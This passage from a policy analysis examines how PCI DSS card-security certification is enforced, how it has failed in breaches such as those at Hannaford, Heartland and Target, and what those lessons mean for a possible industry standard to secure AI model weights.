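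When Fernhill traces the data, it finds that customers have been reading out their card numbers and security codes on recorded customer-service calls. PCI DSS counts audio files as stored data and does not allow Fernhill to keep the codes. Fernhill deletes the recordings and changes the system to stop recording during payment.

The office network also connects freely to the payment servers, which brings every office computer into scope. Fernhill isn't required to separate the two, but it installs firewalls between them to make the assessment smaller and cheaper. The assessor will have to verify that a thief who took over an office computer couldn't affect the security of card data. A similar rule for AI weights would cover every server with a checkpoint on it, along with the management systems that general standards tend to neglect.

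The scan vendor tests Fernhill's internet-facing systems every three months. During the on-site assessment in September, the assessor examines settings and logs, watches employees at work and interviews them. Visiting all 80 shops would take too long, so the assessor visits a sample. The assessor chooses the shops without Fernhill's influence and picks different ones from the year before. The sample can be fairly small if the shops share a standard setup that the assessor has checked.

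One control fails because warehouse managers can log in with only a password to a system that holds card data. Fernhill has ordered a second login check for November, but PCI DSS does not count a scheduled control as in place. Fernhill speeds up the installation, and the assessor returns to test it.

The assessor then completes the Report on Compliance, and Fernhill sends its acquiring bank an Attestation of Compliance, a shorter formal declaration of the result. Companies usually keep the full report confidential, so business partners may see only the attestation. Fernhill chose and paid the firm that passed it, which creates a conflict of interest.

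Fernhill is now certified, but its controls can lapse the following week. Goodspeed cites a Verizon report in which 47.5% of the organisations that had an interim check had not maintained all their PCI DSS controls.

#### When thieves get in

In December, Fernhill finds signs that someone has added code to its checkout page. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) requires it to report the incident within three calendar days of the first reasonable suspicion. Fernhill also has to tell its acquiring bank immediately, send Visa an incident report within three days of the first notice, and hand over the card numbers at risk. The issuing banks can then block or replace the cards.

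After a theft, Visa may require Fernhill to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. Fernhill has five business days to sign a contract, and Visa expects a preliminary report within five more. The networks require more independence at this stage than before a theft. The investigator must report directly to Visa and can't be a firm that has worked for Fernhill in the past three years, which rules out its assessor. If the work falls short, Visa can demand a second investigation at Fernhill's expense.

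The investigator's findings matter more than the September certificate. Visa may waive penalties if the investigation finds no evidence that the merchant was breaking the standard before or during the breach. If Fernhill had let its checkout monitoring lapse in October, passing in September would not protect it from penalties. Companies have been breached after passing, and their disputes with the card networks are often about whether they were still compliant at the time.

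### How a penalty reaches the merchant

Visa's rules bind the banks that belong to its network, and the banks bind merchants through their own contracts. Visa holds the acquiring bank responsible for the compliance of its merchants and any service providers they use. If a merchant breaks the standard or fails to fix a security problem, Visa can charge the bank a "non-compliance assessment", which is in effect a fine. The bank must pay it and may not describe it as a charge that Visa imposed on the merchant.

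Merchant contracts commonly let the acquirer recover the money, so Fernhill would probably end up paying. The networks also have programmes that make the acquirer repay part of what issuing banks lose to fraud and card replacement after a breach. Acquirers have a reason to monitor their merchants because they absorb these costs if a merchant goes bankrupt.

The most severe penalty is losing the ability to accept cards. An acquirer can close a merchant's account, and a network can bar a merchant from taking its cards. Mastercard runs a database called MATCH where acquirers list merchants whose accounts they have closed, and noncompliance with PCI DSS is one of the reasons they can record. Other acquirers check the list before accepting a new merchant, so a listed company may struggle to find any bank that will process its payments, and few retailers could survive that for long.

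Networks have reasons to use this power rarely. If they cut off a large merchant, the network and the acquirer would lose the fees they earn from it, so the threat is less believable against the biggest companies. Mitch and colleagues found that overseers in the industries they studied generally gave companies a chance to correct their failures and reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful ones.

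### Does enforcement depend on government powers?

The card industry enforces PCI DSS through contracts, which doesn't fit Mitch and colleagues' claim that, for both NERC and PCI DSS, "enforcement still depends on government-authorized powers", which the AI industry lacks. The claim is true of NERC, the electricity body that Congress gave the power to penalise companies. But it fits poorly with other parts of the same study, which describe the card industry as acting independently of government and class PCI DSS among regimes that an industry enforces itself. The study's list of legal bases gives only the Council's own standards and guidance for PCI DSS, while every other entry rests on a law, a government order or a regulation.

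If a bank or merchant refused to pay, a court could enforce the contract, as it could any other commercial agreement. But no legislature had to give Visa the power to fine an acquiring bank. Visa has that power because banks and merchants need access to its network. An AI standards body could also manage without a statute if it or its backers controlled something developers needed as badly.

Three US states later wrote parts of the standard into law:

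- Minnesota acted first, in 2007. Its law bars businesses from keeping security codes, PIN data and full magnetic-stripe data after a payment, and makes a business that breaks the rule and suffers a breach reimburse banks for their reasonable costs.
- Nevada passed a law in 2009 that requires businesses accepting cards in the state to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. A compliant business is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally.
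- Washington followed in 2010. Large businesses and payment processors that fail to take reasonable care can owe banks the cost of replacing cards, but not if they had encrypted the data or an assessor had certified them within the year before the breach.

The card networks enforced PCI DSS by contract before any of these laws existed, and they still do in states without one. The laws mainly affect who pays after a theft. In Washington, a recent certificate can protect a company from banks' claims even if its security had deteriorated since the assessment, whereas Visa's waiver depends on the state of the company's security at the time of the breach.

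## Were payment companies breached after passing their assessments?

Thieves have stolen card data from several companies that had recently passed an assessment. One of them, the supermarket chain Hannaford, received its certificate while the thieves were still in its network. The card networks have replied that no company was fully compliant at the time of its breach. Four well-documented cases help test that claim.

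| Company | Last assessment passed | When thieves were inside | Cards affected | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardSystems, a payment processor | Late 2003; Visa accepted it in June 2004 | September 2004 to May 2005 | 239,000 confirmed stolen, up to 40 million exposed | Visa and American Express ended their contracts |
| Hannaford, a supermarket chain | 28 February 2008 | December 2007 to March 2008 | Up to 4.2 million | 26 lawsuits |
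| Heartland, a payment processor | April 2008 | Part of 2008 | About 130 million | $139.4 million by March 2010, before insurance |
| Target, a retail chain | September 2013 | November and December 2013 | About 40 million | At least $248 million |

### CardSystems kept data it should have deleted

CardSystems Solutions had about 115 employees and processed card payments for more than 110,000 small and mid-sized businesses. It passed its assessment before PCI DSS existed, under the Visa security programme that the card networks later based the standard on. Its chief executive told Congress that Cable & Wireless, a Visa-approved assessor, audited the company in late 2003 and found no deficiencies except ones that compensating controls covered (Perry, 2005, *Statement of John M. Perry*). He said Visa accepted the result in June 2004.

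Three months later, an intruder planted a script on CardSystems' servers through an internet-facing application that customers used to look up their data. Every four days the script searched for data copied from cards' magnetic stripes, compressed what it found and tried to send it to an outside site. CardSystems noticed the break-in on 22 May 2005. Investigators could confirm only one successful transfer, of 263,000 records covering 239,000 accounts. The break-in exposed as many as 40 million cards, according to eWeek's *Contradictory Charges Rattle Data-Loss Case*.

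The stolen records came from failed payments. CardSystems had saved them in readable form to find out what had gone wrong, and Perry admitted that this broke Visa's and Mastercard's rules. If the company had followed the rules, the intruder would have found little worth taking. It is less clear whether CardSystems was already breaking the rules when the auditors visited. At the hearing, executives from banks and card companies blamed the auditors. The auditors told eWeek that one witness was either lying or very mistaken, and the dispute later went to court.

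Visa and American Express told CardSystems in July 2005 that they would stop working with it at the end of October. Mastercard gave it until 31 August to comply. Perry told Congress that the company faced "imminent extinction", as eWeek's *CardSystems to Congress* reported.

### Hannaford passed with the thieves inside

Thieves installed malicious software on servers at every Hannaford store. It copied the data on cards' magnetic stripes as customers paid. *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers Co* (Lynch, 2011), an appeals court ruling on a lawsuit by customers, gives the dates as the customers alleged them. The breach began as early as 7 December 2007. Visa notified Hannaford on 27 February 2008. On 8 March the company found how the thieves had got in, and two days later it shut them out. When Hannaford told the public on 17 March, it already knew of about 1,800 cases of fraud.

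Hannaford received its certificate on 28 February, the day after Visa's warning. A congressional investigation established the date from documents, and the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, announced it at a hearing on 31 March 2009 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2009). The thieves had been inside Hannaford's systems for almost twelve weeks when it was certified. An assessor finishes the inspection before the company gets its certificate, so the assessor probably examined the systems while the malicious software was running on them.

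Clarke did not identify a control that had failed. PCI DSS required companies to encrypt card data on public networks but not on their own private ones, so a merchant could send readable card numbers around its internal network without breaking that rule.

Customers filed 26 suits, which the courts combined into one. Lynch and the other two judges let customers seek reimbursement for the reasonable costs of protecting themselves, such as fees for replacement cards. Maine's highest court had already ruled out payment for time and effort alone.

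### Heartland's stolen data did not have to be encrypted

Heartland was a much bigger processor than CardSystems. It handled $66.9 billion in card payments in 2008, and in 2007 it ranked sixth among US companies that process payments for merchants. Heartland Payment Systems' *Form 10-K/A*, its amended annual report for 2008, states that an outside assessor confirmed the company's compliance in April 2008.

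In 2008, malicious software in Heartland's processing system collected card numbers, expiry dates and other data from the magnetic stripe. It took the data in transit during payment authorisation, when the data was unencrypted, as the industry's rules allowed. Heartland found the software in January 2009 after Visa and Mastercard alerted it to suspicious activity, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*. US prosecutors later put the number of stolen cards at about 130 million.

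Heartland's president, Robert Baldwin, told The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, that the company had passed its assessment the previous April but that its measures were clearly "inadequate to stop the attack". Heartland may have let its controls lapse after April, or it may have met a standard that was too weak.

Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels, argued at the hearing that the standard was too weak. He said the software was so sophisticated that most scanning tools would have missed it, and that encryption would have made the stolen data useless. Bob Russo, the general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, replied that other rules protected the internal network, and that a company following them should have stopped the theft or at least been warned in time to cut it off.

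Russo and Jones could both be right. The thieves needed a way in, which a required control might have blocked, and then readable data, which the standard permitted. Anyone writing a standard for AI weights would also have to decide whether to permit readable data in the traffic between chips in a training cluster, which is hard to monitor.

Heartland had spent $139.4 million on the breach by the end of March 2010, and insurers had reimbursed $30.7 million, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. The largest expense was $59.2 million to settle with Visa, which had announced the settlement as a fund of up to $60 million for banks that had issued the affected cards.

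### Target's alarms worked

Target's chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, said after the breach that the company had passed its assessment in September 2013. The law firm Wiggin and Dana points out in *Kill Chain Analysis of Target Data Breach Is a Chilling Read* that Target also had substantial security systems and a sophisticated security staff.

Thieves were in Target's network by November 2013. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, traces the break-in to a small heating and refrigeration contractor that had access to the network. The thieves used the contractor's login, moved from less sensitive systems to those that held customer data, and sent the stolen data to a server in Eastern Europe. Target's security software raised alarms, but the company didn't act on them in time.

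The thieves who breached Target took about 40 million card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. Target had reported $248 million in costs by the time of that report.

PCI DSS already required companies to review their security logs and investigate anything unusual, so Target probably broke the standard by ignoring the alarms. It is less clear whether the network layout that let the thieves reach the card systems also broke it. The standard did not require Target to separate those systems from the rest of its network, only to include connected systems in the assessment.

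An assessor who visited in September could have checked that the alarm system was installed and that someone was responsible for watching it, but not how staff would respond to a real alarm two months later.

### Merchants and card networks before Congress

The 2009 House hearing took place ten weeks after Heartland disclosed its breach. Clarke said that the committee's investigation had found the standard to be of "questionable strength and effectiveness", and that the largest merchants could spend as much as $18 million a year to comply. She thought the standard had some value, but complained that many companies treated it as the most they had to do, even though the rules were updated only every two years and attackers changed their methods faster than that. She wanted much more frequent penetration testing.

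Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, doubted that the system would ever become more secure as long as the card industry wrote the rules.

The two retail witnesses had three main complaints:

- **Ambiguity.** Jones counted more than 220 detailed requirements and said assessors interpreted them differently. One rule required all employees to acknowledge the company's security policy each year. Michaels had about 40,000 employees, and Jones could not tell whether the rule meant all of them or only those who handled cards.
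- **Stored card numbers.** Banks could reverse a payment that a customer disputed unless the merchant produced the receipt, and merchants kept card numbers to find it. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation wanted merchants to keep only an authorisation code and a shortened receipt. The federation had proposed this to the Council in 2007, and Hogan said the card industry dismissed it without addressing its merits.
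- **Unencrypted links to banks.** Michaels encrypted card numbers in its shops but had to decrypt them at headquarters, because its bank did not accept encrypted transactions. Jones had asked for a change for three years. One answer he received was that the banks might consider it if the retailer paid their costs.

Hogan thought the whole scheme was largely a way to move the cost of fraud from banks and card companies to merchants.

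Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud control and investigations, replied that Visa did not require merchants to store full card numbers, and that a receipt with a shortened number was enough to answer a dispute. But Visa acknowledged that it was still working with banks that might be asking for full numbers. So merchants could have been right that their banks required full numbers, even though Visa's rules did not.

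Russo said the Council had to consider what merchants could afford when it came to encryption. Merchants on the Council's consultation programme had told it that encrypting their internal networks would be extremely expensive. None of the more than 350 organisations that had commented on the standard in 2007 had asked for end-to-end encryption. Russo added that Michaels had never joined the programme.

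The gap that the Heartland thieves exploited survived the Council's consultation because merchants and banks would both have had to pay to close it, and neither group pressed for the change. An AI standards body whose members pay for their own compliance could leave a known weakness open for the same reason, even if no member intended to help thieves.

The networks also reported progress. About 90% of large US merchants and 80% of processors and other service providers had proved their compliance to Visa, which had offered $20 million in incentives to speed this up. Majka called the removal of forbidden data from merchants' servers one of the standard's success stories. Thieves who broke into a company could once take three to five years' worth of records, but no longer could. Jones, the standard's sharpest critic on the panel, agreed that card data was safer than before PCI DSS, but thought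 it would probably have become safer without the standard too.

### "Never" compliant at the time of a breach

Russo told the subcommittee that the Council had "never found a breached entity" in full compliance at the time of the breach. Visa made a similar claim about every breach it knew of, and added that gaps in the breached company's controls had been major contributors each time.

Russo's claim would be true if an investigator found any violation at all, even one that had nothing to do with the theft. Russo counted more than 225 requirements in the standard. If a careful company met each of 225 requirements 99% of the time, and failures were independent, it would meet all of them at once only about 10% of the time. An investigator who arrived at a random moment would find a violation at about nine in ten such companies, including companies that had never been breached. Real failures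 aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a long list of requirements makes full compliance rare.

Visa's stronger claim would be more convincing if outsiders could check it. Clarke asked in writing how Heartland had broken the standard. Visa answered that it had received the information under a confidentiality agreement and suggested asking Heartland. Russo answered by repeating that an assessment is a snapshot, and did not name a violation. Heartland had offered its forensic reports to any payment organisation that requested them, so parts of the industry could have checked the claim, but the public couldn't.

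#### How a company loses its certificate after a theft

Visa publishes a list of service providers that have proved their compliance. After investigating the breaches at Heartland and another processor, RBS WorldPay, it took both off the list. Visa told Heartland it believed the company had violated its rules and that it planned to put Heartland on probation for two years after a new assessment. Heartland announced that it had passed on 1 May 2009, and Visa put it back on the list from 4 May, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009).

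Removing a breached company from the list is sensible in itself, because merchants rely on the list to choose a processor and should know if investigators have found serious faults. Visa also avoided disrupting merchants' business by not penalising those that stayed with Heartland. It treated Heartland more gently than it had CardSystems, a far smaller company that it cut off. That fits the suspicion that networks hesitate to use their strongest penalty on large customers.

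The networks use these decisions as evidence that the standard works. Disproving that claim would require a breached company that was fully compliant, but the networks decide after the theft whether a company was compliant, based on investigators' reports that outsiders usually can't read. If they find a violation, they count the breach as the company's failure, and they say the earlier certificate doesn't count against them because it described the company's compliance on a different day.

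The networks, which receive the investigators' report, also have a stake in what investigators find. If they found no violation, the company could escape penalties, and the networks would have to explain why their standard hadn't prevented the theft. This doesn't mean that investigators invent violations.

Russo compared the Council to a fire insurer whose inspector finds working smoke detectors, then returns after a fire to find the batteries dead. Ben Ray Luján, a congressman from New Mexico, replied that the inspector responsible for monitoring the system wasn't doing the job. He said only the companies themselves were watching for problems between assessments.

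#### How much of the defence holds up

The networks are right that controls lapse. Companies install new software, change their networks and lose experienced staff, and any of these can undo a control that worked on the day of the assessment. Visa told Congress that the gaps it saw most often were poor monitoring of logs and weak protection of systems, such as corporate websites, that didn't handle payments but were connected to ones that did. Thieves broke into the website and moved from there to the payment systems.

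Investigators outside the card networks found similar failures. Russo cited a 2009 report by Verizon's security business, which found that 95% of breached organisations had no effective tracking and monitoring of network access at the time of the breach. Visa quoted the same report's conclusion that most breaches happened because companies lacked basic controls or applied them inconsistently. Majka said that even when criminals used complex tools, they had got in by simple means that the standard would have addressed every time.

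This defence is strongest for CardSystems, whose chief executive admitted the violation that left readable data for the thieves. Target also failed to carry out a requirement, since it didn't respond to a working alarm. The defence is uncertain for Heartland, because neither Visa nor the Council would explain publicly which rules it had broken, and the thieves took data that Heartland was allowed to leave unencrypted.

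Hannaford is the hardest case for the networks to explain. It passed its assessment when the thieves were already inside, so the networks could not blame a later lapse. Either Hannaford was violating the standard and its assessor missed it, or Hannaford was compliant and Russo's claim was false. In both cases, the certificate was falsely reassuring on the day it was issued.

The defence that a company's controls lapsed after its assessment would be of little use to an AI developer even where it was true, because the developer could lose its weights for good if a control failed for a single week.

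### Why the breaches do not prove the standard useless

These cases include only companies that suffered a breach, so they don't show that certification did nothing. Certified companies that kept thieves out don't appear in the hearings or court records. Majka made this point when he said that nobody knew how many breaches the standard had prevented.

The high rate of certification also affects how many victims are certified. Suppose 900 of 1,000 large merchants are certified, in line with Visa's figure of about 90%, and that certification halves the risk of a breach from 4% a year to 2%. Each year, about 18 certified merchants and 4 uncertified ones would be breached. More than four-fifths of the victims would be certified, even though certification had halved their risk. If certification had no effect, more certified merchants would be breached, but the news stories would look the same.

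The card networks' evidence has the same weakness. Verizon found that 95% of breached organisations monitored their networks poorly, but this would be much more informative alongside the figure for organisations that weren't breached. If nearly all companies monitored poorly, poor monitoring would not explain why only some were breached.

Knowing whether the standard worked would require comparing breach rates at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones. Clarke asked Russo and Majka for hard evidence that the standard had reduced breaches or fraud. Russo said the Council didn't keep statistics on breaches or on who complied, because the banks dealt with the merchants. In a later written answer, he argued that such evidence could only be inferential, and pointed out that fraud rates were at historic lows while card use was rising. But Visa credited the low rates partly to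 its own systems for spotting suspicious payments, which would have cut fraud even if thieves were stealing as many card numbers as before.

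## How much does a passed assessment show about real security?

Hannaford's certificate was wrong on the day it received it. A pass can also mislead when the assessor has done everything properly, for four separate reasons:

- An assessment describes the company at the time of the visit, and controls can lapse soon afterwards.
- The assessor examines a sample of systems, and the rest may be different.
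- The assessment covers only the systems in its declared scope.
- The assessor checks for a list of controls, which is not the same as checking that an attacker would fail.

### Controls lapse within months

Verizon, the American telecoms company, has a large business assessing other companies against PCI DSS. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the results of interim assessments, which take place some months before a company's formal yearly assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment.

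| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The share of companies in full compliance peaked in 2016 and was lowest in 2023, the latest year in the series. But the average company in 2023 lacked only 4.5% of the required controls, a smaller gap than in 2019, when almost twice the share of companies complied fully. A company falls short of full compliance whether it has mislaid one policy document or stopped installing security updates, so the full-compliance figure is a poor guide to how easy it was to steal from these companies.

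More worryingly, companies were worst at testing their own security, and only 47.6% met all the requirements for it in 2023. The largest single gap, 38.5%, was in regular scans for weaknesses. Security Management's *Payment Problems*, an article on an earlier edition, lists some of the causes. Companies put off scanning until a month before they need a clean result, then find problems too complex to fix in time. Staff change jobs and nobody takes over the scans, or old equipment no longer gets updates. A company that has stopped scanning is less likely to notice when its other controls fail.

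These companies are not a random sample. In 2018 the database held about 2,400 assessment reports going back to 2012 and was growing by about 400 a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The latest data come from six assessment firms, including Verizon, and the published counts fit only about 35 reports for 2022 and 65 for 2023, so the 14.3% for 2023 is about nine companies. The sample also leaves out the many small merchants that only fill in a questionnaire. Verizon acknowledges that the data are biased and doesn't know what share of the world's assessments they cover. It attributes the recent decline partly to the pandemic, which reduced the number of reports, and partly to the work of moving to version 4.0.

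Verizon also has a commercial interest in the findings, because evidence of lapses between yearly assessments helps to sell year-round services. It has offered PCI security consulting and assessments since 2002 and has more than 100 assessors, and an infographic about the findings includes a prompt to contact a Verizon representative. Loïc Breat, who runs part of its European security business, describes companies' habit of tidying up before each assessment as a "peak and valley" pattern that creates "an illusion of security", and *Beyond PCI* (Breat 2025) recommends continuous compliance instead. The other five contributors sell assessments too.

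The broad finding is still plausible, because small monthly risks add up quickly. Suppose a company has twelve controls that all work on the day of its assessment. Each has a 2% chance of lapsing in any month, independently of the others, and nobody repairs a lapsed control before the next assessment.

- All twelve survive the first month with probability 0.98¹², or about 78%.
- All twelve survive six months with probability 0.98⁷², or about 23%.
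- All twelve survive eleven months with probability 0.98¹³², or about 7%.

After eleven months, each control still has an 80% chance of being in place. Nearly every such company would have lost at least one control, though most would still work.

Real lapses cluster, with some companies meeting every requirement and others failing several at once. In Verizon's 2023 results, 14.3% of companies had kept all twelve of the standard's main requirements. If lapses were independent, the results for the individual requirements would imply a share of only about 1%. Clustering matters for model weights because RAND's higher security levels depend on several independent layers of protection, and a badly run company could lose more than one at the same time.

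### Samples and scope leave things out

Suppose thieves have tampered with the card terminals in three of the 80 shops run by Fernhill, the invented clothing chain. An assessor who visits eight shops chosen at random has about a 73% chance of missing all three. Sampling is good at finding problems common to every site, such as a bad setting in the standard equipment, but poor at finding exceptions, such as a forgotten copy of a model's weights on one researcher's server.

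Verizon acknowledged this limit in an earlier edition, saying that a pass proves only that the company could demonstrate compliance "at that moment" for the sites, devices and systems the assessor checked (quoted in Digital Transactions, *Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations Fall Out of PCI Compliance a Year Later*, 2015).

An assessor can choose a sample without the company's influence, but the scope depends much more on the company's own account of where its data goes. In Verizon's 2023 data, 27.7% of companies fell short on keeping an inventory of the hardware and software in scope. An assessor may never hear of a system that is missing from the inventory, and a thief could still start there. An AI developer's inventory would go out of date quickly because researchers create new copies of weights all the time.

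### An online shop with 35 planted flaws

Most online merchants never have an on-site assessment, so the quarterly scan is the main outside check on their security. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested the scans by building a flawed online shop and trying to get certificates for it.

The researchers built their test shop, BuggyCart, on software that real merchants use, but gave it a dummy payment system and took it offline after each scan. They planted 35 flaws. Some were configuration mistakes, such as an expired security certificate or a database that anyone on the internet could reach, and others were programming errors, such as a login page that let an attacker send commands to the database (SQL injection). Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping card security codes, which outside scans can't see. Of the 29 flaws that a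 scan could detect, the rules required a merchant to fix 26 before passing.

The researchers tried six scanning services, four approved by the PCI Security Standards Council and two that weren't. Each service first scanned the shop with all its flaws in place. The researchers then repaired only what the service required and ordered new scans until the shop passed.

| Service | Approved? | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification, out of 29 |
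|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even Scanner 2, the strictest, passed it with seven flaws that the rules required merchants to fix. Higher prices didn't reliably buy stricter scans, since the $250 service left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology, so the experiment compared only five distinct systems.

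The scanners missed some flaws. None of the six detected either SQL injection flaw, or that the shop accepted sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. Some services also passed the shop despite finding flaws. All six found the exposed database, but only two made the researchers close it, although the Council's guidelines say that an exposed database should cause a failure. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that five of the six services broke those guidelines.

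A vendor could stop passing sites with known flaws by following the rules, but finding hidden ones is harder. Each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they did search for flaws. The researchers also tried four general website scanners, and only one of them found either SQL injection. Scanner 2 raised a false alarm about the shop's currency menu, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to clear it.

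The researchers tested only four of the Council's 97 approved vendors, choosing them partly for their reputation and price. They withheld the names because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results. Those terms also make it hard for a merchant to learn which scanners work.

#### The survey of live shops

Rahaman and colleagues then wrote a scanner that wouldn't disturb working websites and used it to run 17 checks on 1,203 sites that take card payments. Of these sites, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented a pass, and 43% had two or more. The database port was open to the internet on 59 sites, and 169 sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection. The researchers reviewed the results for 100 of the sites by hand and found only one false alarm.

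The most common serious flaw behind the 86% figure, found on 63% of sites, was the lack of a check that scripts from other companies hadn't been altered. Thieves do exploit such scripts, but they have to tamper with one first, which is harder than getting into an open database. The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks are supposed to require it. Some banks may not have enforced this, and some online merchants didn't yet need scans. The survey shows that many live shops fell short of the standard, but not how many of them held a certificate.

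#### What changed afterwards

The researchers sent their paper to the Council in May 2019, and the Council forwarded it to the companies that run the test sites used to qualify scan vendors. The Council told the researchers that it keeps changing those tests so that vendors can't game them, and that it warns or removes vendors after customer complaints. The researchers also began alerting the owners of sites with open databases or outdated remote-access software, and found that a few sites, including Netflix, had already fixed their problems.

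Rahaman and colleagues did not retest the six services or report that any had improved. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues still cited the study as evidence that companies with significant weaknesses can get certificates. Separately, the script rules in version 4.0 address the most common serious flaw in the survey.

### When outsiders check a company's own answers

Scans test only a small part of PCI DSS, and merchants report on the rest themselves. Rahaman and colleagues examined the longest merchant questionnaire and judged that an outside scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of its 340 questions. The merchant's bank has to trust the merchant's answers to the other 309. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, although a card network may fine the merchant if a breach later exposes the false answer.

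The US Defense Department relied on its contractors in much the same way. Their contracts required them to follow NIST-based security rules when they held controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. According to Inside Defense, the military services and defence agencies had no process for verifying that contractors did so.

The Secretary of Defense requested the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). Besides the missing multifactor authentication that Mitch and colleagues cite, the auditors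 found that contractors generally did not follow the rules consistently, according to FCW's *Defense contractors aren't securing sensitive information, watchdog finds* (2019).

Nine companies are too few to estimate how many contractors were breaking the rules. But the department as a whole had no process for checking contractors' security, so officials couldn't tell which contractors were secure and which only said they were. Inside Defense reported that another of the inspector general's audits found similar failures among contractors doing military research.

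An outside check can also be too narrow to reveal much. The US health department audited health organisations in 2016 and 2017 under HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that its HIPAA audits had been too narrow to assess effectively whether organisations were protecting electronic records. Mitch and colleagues, who cite this finding, add that the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

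### What continuous monitoring adds

In continuous monitoring, software keeps checking whether controls are working, so staff can repair a lapse without waiting for the next assessment. If the company with twelve controls found and fixed every lapse at the end of each month, its chance of having all twelve in place would never fall below 78%, compared with 7% after eleven months without repairs.

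But over a full year, the company would still have about a 95% chance of at least one lapse. Monitoring shortens lapses but doesn't make them rare. Shorter lapses help a shop a lot, because thieves who collect card numbers as customers pay get fewer in a week than in a year. They help an AI developer less, because a thief could copy the weights within hours unless caps on outgoing traffic slowed the transfer.

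Monitoring also can't make up for a bad control. A scheme in Verizon's report scores a control from 0 to 3 on how well the company designs, applies, monitors and regularly evaluates it. A zero for design or application reduces the whole score to zero, however closely the company watches the control. Monitoring software also needs an accurate list of systems to watch and people who respond to its alarms. When Target's alarms went off, nobody acted on them.

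### What attack tests add

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that a company has a firewall with approved settings. A penetration tester tries to get past the firewall or looks for a way in that the checklist doesn't mention. Testers can also combine several small weaknesses, each of which might look harmless to an auditor. PCI DSS already requires penetration tests, but in Verizon's 2023 data, 15.4% of companies fell short on showing that they had fixed the flaws their testers found and had tested again.

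A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, especially if the real attacker is stronger than the testers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state agency has a way to steal a developer's weights, and that testers would find it 60% of the time if it exists. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 29%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%.

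For state-backed theft, the second case is probably closer to the truth. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state as 100 specialists working for a year, while a commercial test might involve a few people for a few weeks. Commercial testers also can't bribe employees or plant a recruit for two years, and they have to avoid damaging the systems they test. The Council told Rahaman and colleagues that the need to avoid damage makes some flaws hard to test for, even on an ordinary shopping site. A developer would be even more reluctant to let testers disrupt a training run.

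Mitch and colleagues include independent penetration tests by the government in SAFE-AI, but list only incident reports, scans, audits and continuous monitoring for FASSO. A FASSO certificate would therefore depend on methods that have missed serious flaws at payment companies, unless its members added penetration tests. They could hire commercial testers, but might need a government's help to imitate a state attacker.

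An industry body could also copy Rahaman and colleagues and test its own assessors. With a developer's consent, it could hide a dummy checkpoint on a neglected server, leave it out of the inventory and see whether the assessor finds it. The body would have to keep changing the test, because assessors would learn where to look. Because it would certify only a few developers, it could run the test at every assessment and publish how often assessors missed the checkpoint.

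## What happens when companies choose and pay their own assessors?

Fernhill, the fictional clothing chain, hired the firm that certified it and could have hired another. Companies buy most security assessments this way, just as they buy audits of their accounts. If an AI standards body copied PCI DSS, AI companies would also choose and pay their own assessors.

The assessor is under commercial pressure to pass Fernhill. Fernhill compares firms on the PCI Security Standards Council's list and can favour one with a reputation for being easy to deal with. It pays the firm's fee and may also buy monitoring, penetration tests or consulting from it, so the assessment may be the smaller part of what Fernhill spends there. If the assessor fails Fernhill, the chain has to pay for repairs and explain the failure to its acquiring bank. The next year it can take all its business elsewhere.

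An assessor can give in to this pressure without lying. It can accept a weak compensating control, agree to a narrow scope, or send two people for two days to do a job that needs five people for a week.

### When a false pass pays

A false pass, here, means certifying a company that a proper assessment would have failed. It leaves the assessor better off financially if

*q* × *V* > *p* × *C*

where

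- *q* is how much a fail raises the chance that the client leaves,
- *V* is the profit the assessor expects from that client in future years,
- *p* is the chance that someone exposes the false pass,
- *C* is what exposure would cost the assessor in lost accreditation, lost clients and lawsuits.

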